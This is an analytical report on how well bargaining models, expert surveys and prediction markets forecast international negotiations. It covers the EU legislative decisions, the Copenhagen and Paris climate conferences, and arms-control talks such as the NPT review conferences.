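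Each state starts the next round somewhere between its old position and the one it conceded to, staying closer to the old one on issues it cares about. Researchers usually run ten rounds, after which positions hardly move. A real conference involves too many possible trades to work through by hand. *Forecasting the Paris 2015 UNFCCC Negotiations* (Stokman and Thomson, 2015) applied the model to 15 countries and groups and 13 issues, and found 129 possible trades in the first round and 1,330 over all ten. In one of them, the United States would give way to China on assessing countries' climate plans, and China would give way on the amount of climate finance.

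Trades also affect states that take no part in them. Suppose state G wants 50 on both inspections and finance but has too little influence to change the averages. The trade between E and F moves both outcomes from 30 points away from G's position to 50 points away. A state that wanted strict inspections and little finance would gain without conceding anything. The researchers add up these side effects. If important states lose more from other states' deals than they gain from their own, the researchers treat this as a sign that the talks may fail. That makes the Exchange Model more useful than a weighted mean for predicting whether states will reach an agreement at all.

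The model's inputs are each state's position on every issue, the issue's salience to that state, and the state's influence. For Paris, researchers took the positions mainly from documents. They relied on practitioners for most of the salience and influence scores because documents contain little information about either. Many of these practitioners worked for the European Commission or the Dutch and British governments, which were parties to the talks. China and the United States received influence scores of 100, the EU 75, and a group of left-wing Latin American governments 5.

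Stokman and Thomson also list scores for how much each participant wanted an agreement, from 100 for the small island states to 10 for Russia and 5 for the Arab states. These scores are the closest thing in their data to reservation points, but the Exchange Model doesn't use them. A simulation can therefore show positions converging even if a state that barely wants a deal could block it.

### The Predictioneer's Game

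Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's models are about pressure instead of trade. In his older one, often called the expected utility model, each state decides whether to challenge another state's position. The value to A of challenging B is

$$s_B\left[P\,U_{\text{win}} + (1-P)\,U_{\text{lose}}\right] + (1-s_B)\,U_{\text{win}}$$

where $s_B$ is B's salience, which serves as the chance that B resists, $P$ is A's chance of winning if it does, and the $U$ terms are the values of winning and losing. If B's salience is 0.6, $P$ is 0.7, and winning is worth 1 and losing 0, a challenge is worth 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.82. A challenges if that is more than it expects from leaving B alone.

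The newer model, the Predictioneer's Game, gives states more choices. Every state plays a separate game with every other, once as the first mover and once as the second, so 16 participants play 240 games in each round. When state $i$ moves first, a game runs as follows:

1. State $i$ asks $j$ to shift its position. If $i$ makes no proposal, $j$ may open instead.
2. State $j$ accepts or makes a counter-proposal.
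3. After a counter-proposal, $i$ offers a compromise or tries to coerce $j$ by imposing costs on it.
4. If $i$ offered a compromise, $j$ either negotiates an agreement or coerces $i$.
5. The target of any coercion retaliates or gives in.

States don't know how tough the others are. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, distinguishes hawks, who would rather coerce than compromise, from doves, and states that retaliate from those that give in. Each state starts by assuming a 50 percent chance of either type and revises this with Bayes' rule as it sees how the others behave. Suppose hawks would coerce in 80 percent of such situations and doves in 20 percent. After one coercive move, the probability that a state is a hawk is

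$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

and after a second it is 0.94.

The model uses the same inputs as the Exchange Model plus a score for flexibility. A state with a score of 0 would rather have no agreement than compromise, and one with 100 would accept anything to get a deal. The score also determines which proposals a state will consider. A state at 20 with a flexibility of 30 would consider moving to 45, which is 25 points away, but not to 60 unless another state could force it to. The state's new position is the weighted mean of the credible proposals it receives. The forecast for the round is the weighted mean of all credible proposals, averaged with the means from the rounds just before and after.

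The game stops when the average state expects to be worse off in the next round. Sprinz and colleagues add that it also stops when a state with a veto thinks stopping is better than continuing. Bueno de Mesquita calls his stopping conditions examples of "arbitrary heuristic rules", and they can leave it unclear when a negotiation will end. *Predicting Paris* (Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita, 2015) found that talks on who should pay for climate action might stop in round 1 or round 5. A round has no fixed length, so the forecaster also has to judge how many will fit before a deadline.

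The researchers estimate uncertainty by running the model repeatedly with randomly varied inputs. Their forecast for how the Paris deal would divide obligations between rich and poor countries was 58, with a 95 percent interval from 50 to 66. This interval accounts for possible errors in the inputs but not in the model itself, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The people who supply the inputs vary too. Government analysts provided them for early applications at the CIA, and students gathered some later inputs from the internet. For the climate study, the researchers judged salience and flexibility themselves, from interviews and from how often and how strongly states had expressed their positions. States may bluff about their flexibility, as they may about their reservation points.

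### A test on European Union decisions

The best comparison of these models comes from *The European Union Decides*, a 2006 book edited by Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman, Christopher Achen and Thomas König. The book covers 162 disputed issues in 66 legislative proposals from before the EU's 2004 enlargement. For each issue, experts placed the 15 member states, the Commission and the European Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100 and estimated how much each one cared about it. Researchers then applied their models to the same data.

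Some models focused on formal rules, such as who proposes a law and how many votes it needs. Others simulated bargaining, and a third group combined the two. *Evidence with insight* (Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, 2006), the book's closing chapter, reports that the bargaining models did best and the formal-rule models did worst. The weighted mean was the most accurate overall, and the Exchange Model did not improve on it. Bueno de Mesquita's older model was only slightly better than the formal-rule models.

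According to Golub, even the most accurate model typically missed by 17 to 27 points, depending on the voting rule and procedure. A plain average of the positions was just as accurate, although it ignores influence and salience, which take many hours of expert interviews to estimate.

Bueno de Mesquita later reran several methods on the 162 issues and added the Predictioneer's Game. These are his results when all participants have equal influence:

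| Method | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 22.5 | 14.4 |
| Predictioneer's Game | 22.8 | 12.7 |
| Median voter | 28.2 | 20.0 |
| Older Bueno de Mesquita model | 30.2 | 20.5 |

Half the forecasts had errors smaller than the median error. The median is lower than the mean for every method because some forecasts were very far off. If outcomes were spread evenly along the scale, someone who always guessed 50 would have a mean error of 25. Real outcomes were probably not spread evenly, so this is only a rough baseline, but it suggests that none of these methods was very precise.

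Using formal voting power as the measure of influence raised the mean error to 23.7 for the weighted mean and 25.8 for the Predictioneer's Game. This fits other research on the EU, where Golub notes that states with more votes are no better at getting the outcomes they want. Golub also searches for influence scores that fit past outcomes better, but a forecaster would have to show that those scores work on new decisions too.

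The average probably did well because EU governments try to satisfy everyone, even when a majority could outvote the rest. They need one another's help on later laws, so they avoid exploiting a temporary advantage. Schneider and colleagues also explain why trading didn't help. In the Exchange Model's simulations, the harm to states outside the deals was about twice the benefit, so such deals would have made consensus harder.

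Flexibility may be more valuable than the other inputs. Bueno de Mesquita had expert estimates of it for nine further EU issues, and on these the Predictioneer's Game had a mean error of 8.9 points, compared with 11.8 for the weighted mean. When he gave every participant the same flexibility score, the model's error rose to about 22 points. The model might also have done better on the 162 issues in the table if he had had flexibility estimates for them. But nine issues is a very small sample, and the EU had already decided them when he tested the model.

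A more serious limitation for predicting treaties is that the comparison covers only proposals that ended in a decision, leaving out those that the Commission withdrew or the member states postponed. A method could therefore score well without being able to predict whether talks will succeed or fail. The weighted mean in particular produces a number even when talks are about to collapse.

### Are the models right ninety percent of the time?

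Sprinz and colleagues write that the Predictioneer's Game and its predecessors predict outcomes accurately "over ninety percent of the time". As an example of the evidence, they cite a 1996 review. Bueno de Mesquita presented the Predictioneer's Game 13 years later, in a book of that name, so the review can support the claim only for the older model.

The figure comes from evaluations by Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst, which Bueno de Mesquita says covered more than 1,700 cases. Feder distinguished forecasts that were "on target", meaning roughly right, from those that hit the "bull's eye". Bueno de Mesquita reports that in a 1995 evaluation, the model and the experts who supplied its inputs were each on target about 90 percent of the time. The model hit the bull's eye about 60 percent of the time, twice as often as the experts.

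Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, pointed out in 2002 that the model's 90 percent accuracy was no better than the experts'. Bueno de Mesquita replies that Green ignored the difference in precision, and that the model was right when it and the experts disagreed. This is a good answer to the charge that the model adds nothing, but it also means that the evidence for the model is the gap between 60 and 30 percent, so 90 percent is the wrong figure to advertise.

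Even that gap is hard to interpret without knowing how close a forecast had to be to count as accurate. Bueno de Mesquita concedes that the meaning of the accuracy figures is "not as clear as I would like", because most of the reported assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy. The figures also lack a baseline, such as the hit rate of always predicting "no change".

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for testing expert forecasts, objected that a CIA report was not enough and that models should compete openly in peer-reviewed publications. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, accepts this standard but says he and others had already met it with hundreds of forecasts, most of them published or accepted for publication before the outcomes were known. He adds that several articles tested his model against rivals, often with a supporter of the rival approach as an author,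 and that his usually won. He acknowledges that other models did better in the 2006 comparison on EU decisions, but says the Predictioneer's Game has since outperformed them on the same data. On the full set of 162 issues, its median error is lower than theirs, but its mean error is not.

In 1984 Bueno de Mesquita published an impressive forecast that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would dominate Iranian politics, with a slight advantage for Khamenei. Five years later Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani became president. But a few successes like this don't show how often the forecasts are right. To measure that, someone would have to collect all the published forecasts, including the failures, and score them by the same rule.

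Other researchers have had trouble checking the model. Scholz, Calbert and Smith, in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, tried to rebuild the older version for Australia's defence research agency. They found significant errors in the published equations and no published account of how Bueno de Mesquita collected his data. He has said he can't release the code because his former firm owns it, but that his papers contain enough of the mathematics for others to build something similar. Scholz and colleagues eventually reproduced his published results fairly closely by combining equations from several of those papers. They still had concerns about how sensitive the model is to its inputs and whether it settles on a stable answer.

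Bueno de Mesquita explains the weak EU results by saying that his models are meant for disputes in which coercion is possible. He expects them to do less well when the same participants meet repeatedly and trade favours. That is plausible, but it limits how far the 90 percent figure applies to treaties, since many UN negotiations bring the same delegations together year after year. The climate talks are a clear example, and researchers published forecasts from both the Exchange Model and the Predictioneer's Game before the Paris conference began.

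## How accurate were forecasts of the climate negotiations?

The UN climate conferences in Copenhagen in 2009 and Paris in 2015 had much the same aim, a global successor to the Kyoto Protocol, but only Paris succeeded. Researchers published forecasts before each conference. The Copenhagen forecasts were right, but so were commentators who used no model. The Paris forecasts are a better test because researchers ran two bargaining models and a survey of experts on the same 13 issues and then scored the results. The experts' averaged answers were the most accurate, and the better models did about as well as predicting the middle of the scale for each issue.

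### Two forecasts of failure at Copenhagen

Frans Stokman applied the Exchange Model, which simulates parties trading concessions on one issue for concessions on another, to the 2009 Copenhagen talks. According to Sprinz and colleagues, he predicted that two disputes would block a comprehensive treaty: whether it would extend the Kyoto Protocol, and whether developing countries would have to make emissions cuts that others could verify. Pashley (2015), a climate reporter, adds that Stokman expected a weak, voluntary agreement with slightly deeper pledges than Kyoto's and a limited fund for adaptation.

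Two months before the conference, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita made a blunter forecast. In *The Predictioneer's Game*, a talk about his book of that name, he predicted "a feel-good agreement" that would mean nothing (Bueno de Mesquita, 2009). He argued that universal treaties either require no change from most members or have no way to punish those that fail to change. He said Kyoto had required no change in emissions from 137 of its 175 signatories.

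The conference produced the Copenhagen Accord, a political text built on voluntary pledges, which delegates "took note" of but did not adopt. Both men were right that there would be no binding treaty. Stokman's forecast was more useful because he also predicted where the talks would get stuck. Verification of developing countries' actions did become the central American demand, according to *Implications of the Copenhagen Accord for Global Climate Governance*. Bueno de Mesquita's claim that the agreement would mean nothing is more doubtful. Sprinz and colleagues write that Copenhagen led to a system in which countries set their own pledges, and that this arguably laid the foundations for the Paris Agreement.

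Neither forecast was unusual. Grist's *Lower expectations for Copenhagen, says Foreign Affairs journal* (2009) reports that Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used no model, called the odds of a comprehensive treaty "vanishingly small". Opinion was still divided in October. E-International Relations quotes a hopeful BBC report from 19 October and a New York Times article from the next day that described a binding treaty as unlikely. Someone who read only the pessimists and gave a treaty a 5 percent chance would have had a Brier score of 0.0025, which a model could hardly have improved on.

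Bueno de Mesquita's next climate forecast was less accurate. After the 2010 conference in Cancún, he told Scientific American's *Game Theory* that governments would probably never conclude a major treaty to reduce greenhouse gases, and that any such treaty would not work. He also thought a repeat of Copenhagen was the more likely result at the 2011 conference in South Africa. Instead, states launched negotiations there that led to the Paris Agreement four years later. Whether he was right that a treaty would not work is still open and can't be settled from negotiating records. A forecast of "no treaty, or else a useless one" is hard to score because the forecaster can claim to be right after almost any conference.

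### The Copenhagen Prediction Market

A research centre at the University of New South Wales instead ran a prediction market on the Copenhagen negotiations, in which people traded shares that paid out if a particular event happened. *The Copenhagen Prediction Market (COPPM)* (Betz, Cludius and Twomey, 2011) describes 17 markets, each on one question. The question about the EU's emission target for 2020, for example, had five shares, one for a cut of less than 20 percent, one for 20 to 24 percent, and so on. The winning share paid 100 in play money and the others paid nothing, so a price of 70 meant traders thought an outcome was about 70 percent likely.

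People who entered a market received 5,000 in play money and 50 complete sets of its shares. The three best traders in each market won carbon credits to offset up to a year of their own emissions. Anyone could join, and CEEM's *The Copenhagen Prediction Market* reports that more than 100 people did. But eight of the 17 markets had fewer than 20 active traders, and the market on the deadline for a binding treaty attracted 65 people, of whom only 34 traded.

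The organisers report that prices generally responded well to news from the conference. However, some prices were inconsistent with one another. The shares in a market should cost 100 in total, because exactly one of them will pay 100. If a complete set sells for 120, anyone who owns a set can sell it for a guaranteed profit of 20, and such sales push prices back down. Too few participants looked for these opportunities, so the errors persisted.

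Betz and colleagues list results for 15 markets. In eight, the share with the highest price at the end was the correct one. Given the number of shares in each market, someone choosing at random would have got about four right. Traders correctly expected that the conference would set no deadline for a binding agreement and that India would accept no binding commitment. They were wrong about Japan's target and about the price of carbon credits, which they expected to be at least €14 but was €11.15.

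Eight out of 15 is a poor result, given that traders could keep making predictions until an official read out the final statement on the morning of 19 December, when most of the bargaining was over. However, some of the misses were probably due more to how the questions were written than to the traders' judgment. In the market on the long-term temperature goal, the correct answer was below two degrees, but traders may have bought the share for two degrees or more because its label, "LONG2-450", looked like the familiar "two-degree target". On funding for developing countries, traders expected $10–14 billion a year. The official result was less than $10 billion, but only because the accord promised a sum "approaching" $30 billion over three years rather than the full $30 billion.

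The organisers had expected such problems and set up an independent committee of experts, which had to decide 13 of the 17 markets. One market stayed undecided, and the organisers settled another by lottery. The organisers recommend writing clearer share definitions, publishing the method for deciding outcomes, and running fewer markets or recruiting more traders. Delegates were too busy to take part, but media coverage attracted outsiders. A market that opened months earlier would be more useful to a forecaster, but longer-running markets on the talks at two existing platforms had little or no trading.

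Betz, Cludius and Twomey (2014), in *Designing prediction markets for international negotiations*, add that the market needs benchmarks. An obvious benchmark for the national targets would be what each government had announced before the conference.

### How the researchers tested forecasts of Paris

Sprinz and colleagues prepared their study of the Paris conference in early 2015. They identified 13 disputed issues from interviews with negotiators, states' submissions and the first draft of the agreement, and drew a scale from 0 to 100 for each. They grouped the parties into 16 countries and blocs, such as the United States, the EU and the African Group. The team placed each country or bloc on the scales using 185 documents dating back to 2011, interviews and its own knowledge of the talks.

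The researchers used these data in the Exchange Model and the Predictioneer's Game, Bueno de Mesquita's model of bargaining under threat of coercion. They ran two versions of the Exchange Model. The inclusive version let states trade concessions between any two issues, while the restrictive version allowed trades only between issues in the same group: finance, long-term emission goals, or the remaining issues.

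In September, the team also asked 104 experts to predict what the Paris conference would decide on each scale, regardless of what they wanted. Of the 38 who replied, about a third were researchers and a quarter were government negotiators, and 82 percent came from the UN's group of Western countries. The team published the survey and the model forecasts in October and November, before the conference opened on 30 November.

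The forecasters were cautiously optimistic that states would reach some agreement. Stokman and Thomson expected broad convergence on ten of the 13 issues and serious difficulty on the other three. Sprinz and colleagues wrote that an agreement in Paris or shortly afterwards "may indeed be feasible". Nobody gave a probability, so these forecasts can't be given a Brier score.

Stokman and Thomson also warned that an agreement would be "far more difficult" if negotiators dealt with finance separately, because the number of potential obstacles would rise from three to nine. Sprinz and colleagues later reported evidence that negotiators had handled finance fairly separately. The states reached an agreement anyway, so the version of the model that treated finance separately overestimated the risk of failure, even though it came closer than the other version to predicting what the agreement said.

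### The results

After the conference, the researchers placed the outcome on each scale and calculated how far off the forecasts had been. Two of the issues, the emission goals for 2050 and 2100, had incomplete data, so the last column leaves them out:

| Forecast | Mean error, 13 issues | Mean error, 11 issues |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the experts | 14.92 | 11.64 |
| Restrictive Exchange Model | 18.62 | 17.10 |
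| Predictioneer's Game | 19.54 | 19.27 |
| Individual experts | 20.75 | 21.45 |
| Inclusive Exchange Model | 24.38 | 22.45 |

The paper gives a mean error of 18.02 for the Predictioneer's Game on 11 issues, but the forecasts in its table give 19.27. The paper's forecasts also differ slightly from those published before the conference, because the researchers later gave both models the same estimates of influence. This hardly changes the overall result. Stokman and Thomson's original forecasts would have had mean errors of 23.8 for the inclusive version and 18.5 for the restrictive one.

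Sprinz and colleagues present the gap between the averaged and the individual experts as their main finding. The average was more accurate on all 13 issues, and their statistical test rates this as highly significant. But an average can never do worse on this measure. For any forecasts $f_i$ from $n$ experts and any outcome $o$,

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i - o\right| \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|f_i - o\right|$$

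If two experts predict 20 and 60 and the outcome is 50, their errors are 30 and 10, which average 20. Their average forecast, 40, is off by only 10 because one guessed too low and the other too high. If both had guessed too low, the error of their average forecast would have equaled the average of their errors. The result of 13 out of 13 therefore shows only that the experts fell on both sides of the outcome every time. The size of the gap, about six points, is more informative because it shows how much a forecaster gained by asking 38 people instead of one.

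The experts' typical answers were even more accurate than their average. Slides that Sprinz and colleagues showed shortly before the conference list two more numbers beside each average, apparently the experts' median and most common answers. These two numbers are identical on each of the 11 issues. Their mean error is 7.3 points, and they match the outcome exactly on six issues. For example, the average forecast on whether states would review one another's future climate plans in advance was 42, because some experts expected a strict review. The typical answer was 20, a review of the plans' combined effect only, which is what Paris decided. Part of this advantage is artificial, since the experts and the people who scored the outcome mostly chose from the same labelled points.

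The difference between the experts and the models is less certain. The experts' average forecast beat the Predictioneer's Game on nine issues and lost on four, and beat the restrictive Exchange Model on eight and lost on five. Neither result is statistically significant. Thirteen linked issues from one conference are too few to rank the methods reliably, and the researchers recommend repeating the comparison at other climate conferences and other negotiations.

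### Where the forecasts went wrong

The largest errors were on money and long-term goals:

| Issue | Outcome | Experts' average | Inclusive Exchange Model | Restrictive Exchange Model | Predictioneer's Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of climate finance | 20 | 17 | 60 | 41 | 55 |
| Emission goal for 2050 | 10 | 29 | 69 | 58 | 47 |
| Emission goal for 2100 | 80 | 33 | 91 | 86 | 85 |

On the finance scale, 20 means an unspecified increase above the existing promise of $100 billion a year, and 60 means $300 billion. Stokman and Thomson's published forecast was higher still, at about $375 billion. The Predictioneer's Game gave a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75. The researchers noted that every industrialised country's position was below that interval and that the countries expected to pay might use a veto. Their concern was justified, but the forecast did not reflect it. Both models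 averaged the recipient countries' demands with the paying countries' offers, although the recipients had no way to make the others pay. An estimate of how much the paying countries would accept would probably have been more accurate.

Brazil, China and some other developing countries had no clear position on the 2050 goal. The Exchange Model could use only the positions of the other states, most of which wanted an ambitious goal, so it predicted a cut of around 70 percent. The Paris Agreement set no percentage for 2050. The Predictioneer's Game team had left both long-term goals out of its published forecasts because of the missing data, and added them only for the later comparison.

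The same gap did little harm to forecasts of the goal for 2100. All the model forecasts were close to the outcome, which the researchers coded as a goal of zero net emissions, but the experts did poorly. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100, and the average of 33 would have meant a vague goal with a roadmap.

The Predictioneer's Game also produced overconfident forecasts. About ten of the 11 outcomes should have fallen inside its 95 percent intervals, but only three did, and one of those was exactly on the edge. Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita had noted that their interval for the legal form of emission cuts excluded a binding agreement with non-binding national targets and a duty to report on them. The researchers later coded the Paris Agreement as this kind of agreement. Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita also expected talks on compensation for climate damage to continue well beyond 2015, but the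 Paris Agreement included an article on the subject.

### Could a forecaster have done as well by always guessing 50?

Sprinz and colleagues' table can be used to compare their forecasts with the midpoint of the scale, a comparison they did not make. Predicting 50 on all 13 issues would have given a mean error of 18.8, slightly worse than the restrictive Exchange Model and slightly better than the Predictioneer's Game. The midpoint was closer than the Predictioneer's Game on six issues, further away on six and tied on one. On the 11 issues with better data, the midpoint's error falls to 15.9, which is lower than every model's error but higher than that of the averaged experts.

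This result is discouraging for methods that took months of coding and interviews. However, the researchers decided what the midpoint meant, so it was not a neutral guess. They drew the scales in 2015, after years of talks, and had a good idea of where compromises might lie. On the scale for dividing obligations between rich and poor countries, they put "common but differentiated responsibilities" in light of national circumstances at 50. China and the United States had already used this formula in a joint announcement in November 2014, and it ended up in the Paris Agreement. Someone who predicted 50 on that issue would have benefited from the researchers' knowledge without analyzing the negotiations themselves.

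How accurate a guess of 50 appears also depends on the scale's endpoints. The finance scale ran from $100 billion to $500 billion a year, and 50 stood for $250 billion. If the researchers had ended the scale at $200 billion, 50 would have meant $150 billion, and the same guess would have seemed much more accurate. The existing rules or the latest draft text would be a fairer baseline, because neither depends on the choice of endpoints.

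### What had Paris decided?

All these scores depend on knowing the outcome, which was surprisingly hard to establish for Paris. The researchers first asked 12 independent experts to place the adopted texts on the 13 scales, and six did so. Their answers ranged over more than 20 points on eight of the issues. That is wider than the average error of the better forecasts, so whether a forecast counted as accurate could depend on which expert's placement was used.

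The team then scored the outcomes itself twice, with nearly identical results, and listed the articles behind each score. This makes the scores easy to check, but the team was judging its own forecasts. The similar results show that it scored consistently, but they don't show that the scores were correct.

Five of the 13 outcomes fell between the labelled points on the scales, so the scorers had to choose a number themselves. For example, they gave the legal framework for adaptation a 50, although the nearest labels were 40 for collective, non-binding provisions and 80 for non-binding commitments by individual countries. They could instead have moved three scores ten points to the nearest label: this one to 40, adaptation institutions from 50 to 60, and money reserved for adaptation from 40 to 50. The Predictioneer's Game's error on all 13 issues would then have dropped to 18.8 and the midpoint's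 would have risen to 19.6, reversing their order. The experts' error would still have been lower, at 16.0.

Stokman and Thomson forecast how much climate finance states would promise for 2030, while the scale in the later paper covers 2020. This difference may account for some of the large error on that issue.

Better scoring can't remove the problem completely, because negotiators are often vague on purpose. Sprinz and colleagues point out that an ambiguous text lets many governments claim victory. A member of a large delegation told them that negotiators spent much of the next meeting, in Bonn in May 2016, working out what they had decided in Paris. A forecaster can avoid some disputes over scoring by asking narrower questions, such as whether the text will say that countries "shall" meet their national targets, and by naming in advance who will judge the answers. Narrow questions leave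 out part of what diplomats care about, but two people reading the same treaty should be able to agree on how to score them.

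## What do past arms-control negotiations show about prediction from the record?

Researchers could score the Paris forecasts because they had published them before the conference. Arms control has very few such forecasts. One is Good Judgment Open's *Will the 2020 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference produce a consensus statement* (2019), a question that 246 people answered on a public forecasting website. The pandemic then delayed the conference. The site had ruled in March 2020 that the answer would count as "no" if the conference didn't take place, so the scores mostly measured how quickly people reacted to the virus.

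In Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2019), people with unusually good records on earlier questions put a 91.7 percent chance on Russia and the United States opening no formal talks on a nuclear treaty in the next eight months. If no talks opened, the forecast's Brier score would be 0.007. But the forecast was easy to make, because the United States had announced a week earlier that it was leaving one of the two countries' existing treaties.

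The cases below are tests made after the fact. Anyone who knows the result can find a speech that pointed to it, and tends to forget the speeches that pointed elsewhere. Making the same two simple forecasts in every case reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The majority forecast is that states will adopt what most of them want. The veto forecast is that they will adopt nothing if one participant has rejected a provision that others insist on.

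### Landmines and cluster munitions

The CCW, the consensus body that now also handles autonomous weapons, revised its landmine rules in May 1996. About 40 governments wanted a complete ban, while Russia, China and others wanted to keep the weapon. Both forecasting rules would have predicted no ban, and the CCW only tightened its restrictions. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited states to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban they had not yet negotiated. In December 1996 the UN General Assembly called for such a treaty, with ten abstentions and no votes against, so by then the majority rule would have predicted a ban. States finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, and 122 of them signed it that December.

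Russia and China stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty, as their statements had suggested they would. The United States had voted for the UN General Assembly's resolution but wanted an exception for mines in Korea. It also stayed out when the Oslo conference refused, so its condition was a better predictor of its decision than its vote.

Cluster munitions followed a similar course. In November 2006 CCW members could not agree to negotiate a ban, and Norway announced a separate conference. Of the 49 governments that came to Oslo in February 2007, 46 promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. In May 2008, 107 states adopted one in Dublin, without Russia, China or the United States. Of the three governments that had refused in Oslo, Japan joined the treaty, but Poland and Romania stayed out.

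Treaties can also lose members. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. Nobody could have forecast this from the speeches made in 1997, when the treaty was negotiated.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

Negotiations on a treaty regulating conventional weapons exports also ran by consensus, but they ended in a vote. The first conference, in July 2012, failed after the United States and several other governments asked for more time. According to Oxfam's *UN Diplomats agree to conclude Arms Trade Treaty negotiations in 2013* (2012), a UN General Assembly committee then voted 157 to none, with 18 abstentions, to hold a final conference in March 2013.

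That vote gave no indication of who might block the treaty. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the UN, also lists the committee's votes on separate paragraphs. One state voted against the paragraph that made the July draft the basis for further talks. As in the cybercrime talks, votes on parts of the text revealed resistance that was not visible in the vote on the whole.

Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the treaty on the last day, 28 March, although Iran's president had earlier told Iranian television that his country supported it. Peter Woolcott, the Australian diplomat who presided over the conference, learned only that morning that one state planned to object, and the other two joined during the day. He told reporters that the three had given him the same reasons in private as in public, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by President of Arms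 Trade Treaty Conference*. Their objections were therefore on the record, but it was not clear from the record whether they would accept the text anyway.

The veto forecast was right about the conference, and the majority forecast was right about the General Assembly vote five days later. The United Nations' *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say 'Yes'* records that the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. A forecast that simply copied the 157 votes in favour from November would have been three votes too high.

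Individual votes were harder to predict. The United Nations' *Efforts to Replace Piecemeal System of Global Arms Restraint with Binding Treaty* summarises the speeches of 28 March. India complained that the treaty favoured exporters, Russia defended the three objectors' right to block, and both abstained. Lee's *At UN, ATT Passes With 22 Abstentions* adds that the speeches of Sudan and Belarus suggested they would abstain. But Pakistan made much the same complaint as India and voted yes, so a forecaster who treated every complaint as a refusal to support the treaty would have underestimated the majority. China, which had voted for the final conference, abstained.

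### The nuclear weapons ban

In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons. The negotiating conference could adopt a text by vote, and in July 2017 it adopted one 122 to 1. The Netherlands, which hosts American nuclear weapons as a NATO member, voted against, and Singapore abstained. None of the nuclear-armed states took part.

A forecast that a veto would block the nuclear weapons ban treaty would have been wrong, because no state in the negotiations had a veto. The harder question was which states would join, and their public positions predicted that very well. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states remain outside, as do the NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan, which rely on American nuclear protection. It counts 101 countries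 that have joined or are in the process of joining. That is fewer than the 122 that voted for the text nine years earlier, so a yes vote was closer to a necessary condition for joining than to a commitment to join.

Members of the nuclear weapons ban treaty find it easier to agree without the nuclear powers. At their first review conference, which ended in December 2026, they agreed on help for communities harmed by nuclear tests, but Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they put off creating a trust fund.

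### Three failed reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the NPT, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers agree to pursue disarmament. Members hold a review conference about every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus. By 2019 they had failed at four of nine conferences, but never twice in a row. After the failure of 2015, the conferences of 2022 and 2026 failed as well, so a forecaster who relied on that pattern would have wrongly predicted success in 2022.

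In 2015 the United States objected to a proposal for a conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to paragraphs on Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which its troops had occupied. Mukhatzhanova (2022) recounts in *10th NPT Review Conference* that eight days before the conference ended, a Russian delegate had asked a committee to delete all such paragraphs and warned that they would destroy any chance of consensus. The paragraphs stayed in, yet on the final morning many delegations thought they were about to adopt the document. Russia had been fairly quiet, and diplomats took the lack of changes as a sign of agreement. Russia presented its amendments that afternoon, when it was too late to negotiate.

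An outsider who read that one speech and applied the veto rule would have predicted the outcome better than many people at the conference. But the rule also produces false alarms. States that wanted the 2022 document to endorse the nuclear ban treaty settled for a sentence noting that it existed, and Egypt and the United States quietly resolved the Middle East dispute that had caused the previous conference to fail.

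The best forecast of the 2026 conference came from two specialists, Potter and Bidgood (2025). Their paper, *Waiting for Godot at the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, warned seven months ahead that the conference could collapse over the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear sites. They expected most states to demand a condemnation and the United States to refuse. They were right about the subject of the dispute but wrong about who would object to the text. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the final draft left out the condemnation and included a sentence that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence and Iran rejected it. The American delegation had announced this priority on the first day, so the dispute that ended the talks four weeks later was already evident in the opening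 statements.

Positions also predicted much of the draft's content. The draft shrank from 13 pages to eight as the nuclear powers removed specific commitments on disarmament. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), references to no first use and criticism of arsenal expansion disappeared. So did the paragraph on the Zaporizhzhia plant, apparently because of Russia, so knowing what happened in 2022 would have helped a forecaster in 2026. The exception was support for the treaty banning nuclear tests, which the United States tried and failed to remove. The United States said at the end that it had been ready to accept the draft, so its stated position on testing went further than the minimum it would accept.

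In 2026 the conference president, Do Hung Viet, saw that there was no consensus and never put the draft forward for adoption. No list of objectors therefore exists, and a dataset that recorded only formal objections would show none. The United States blamed Iran for the failure, while Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously.

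### When do states leave a blocked forum?

A veto forecast is often right about a meeting and wrong about the treaty, because supporters can take the text elsewhere. The size of the majority is a poor guide to whether they will:

| Subject | Support for action | What supporters did | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines, 1996 | About 40 states wanted a ban | Accepted Canada's invitation | 5 months |
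| Cluster munitions, 2006 | About 25 states called for a treaty | Met in Oslo | 3 months |
| Arms trade, 2013 | All but three states at the conference | Went to the General Assembly | 5 days |
| Material for nuclear weapons, 2012 | 166 states to 1 | Stayed in the same forum | None left |

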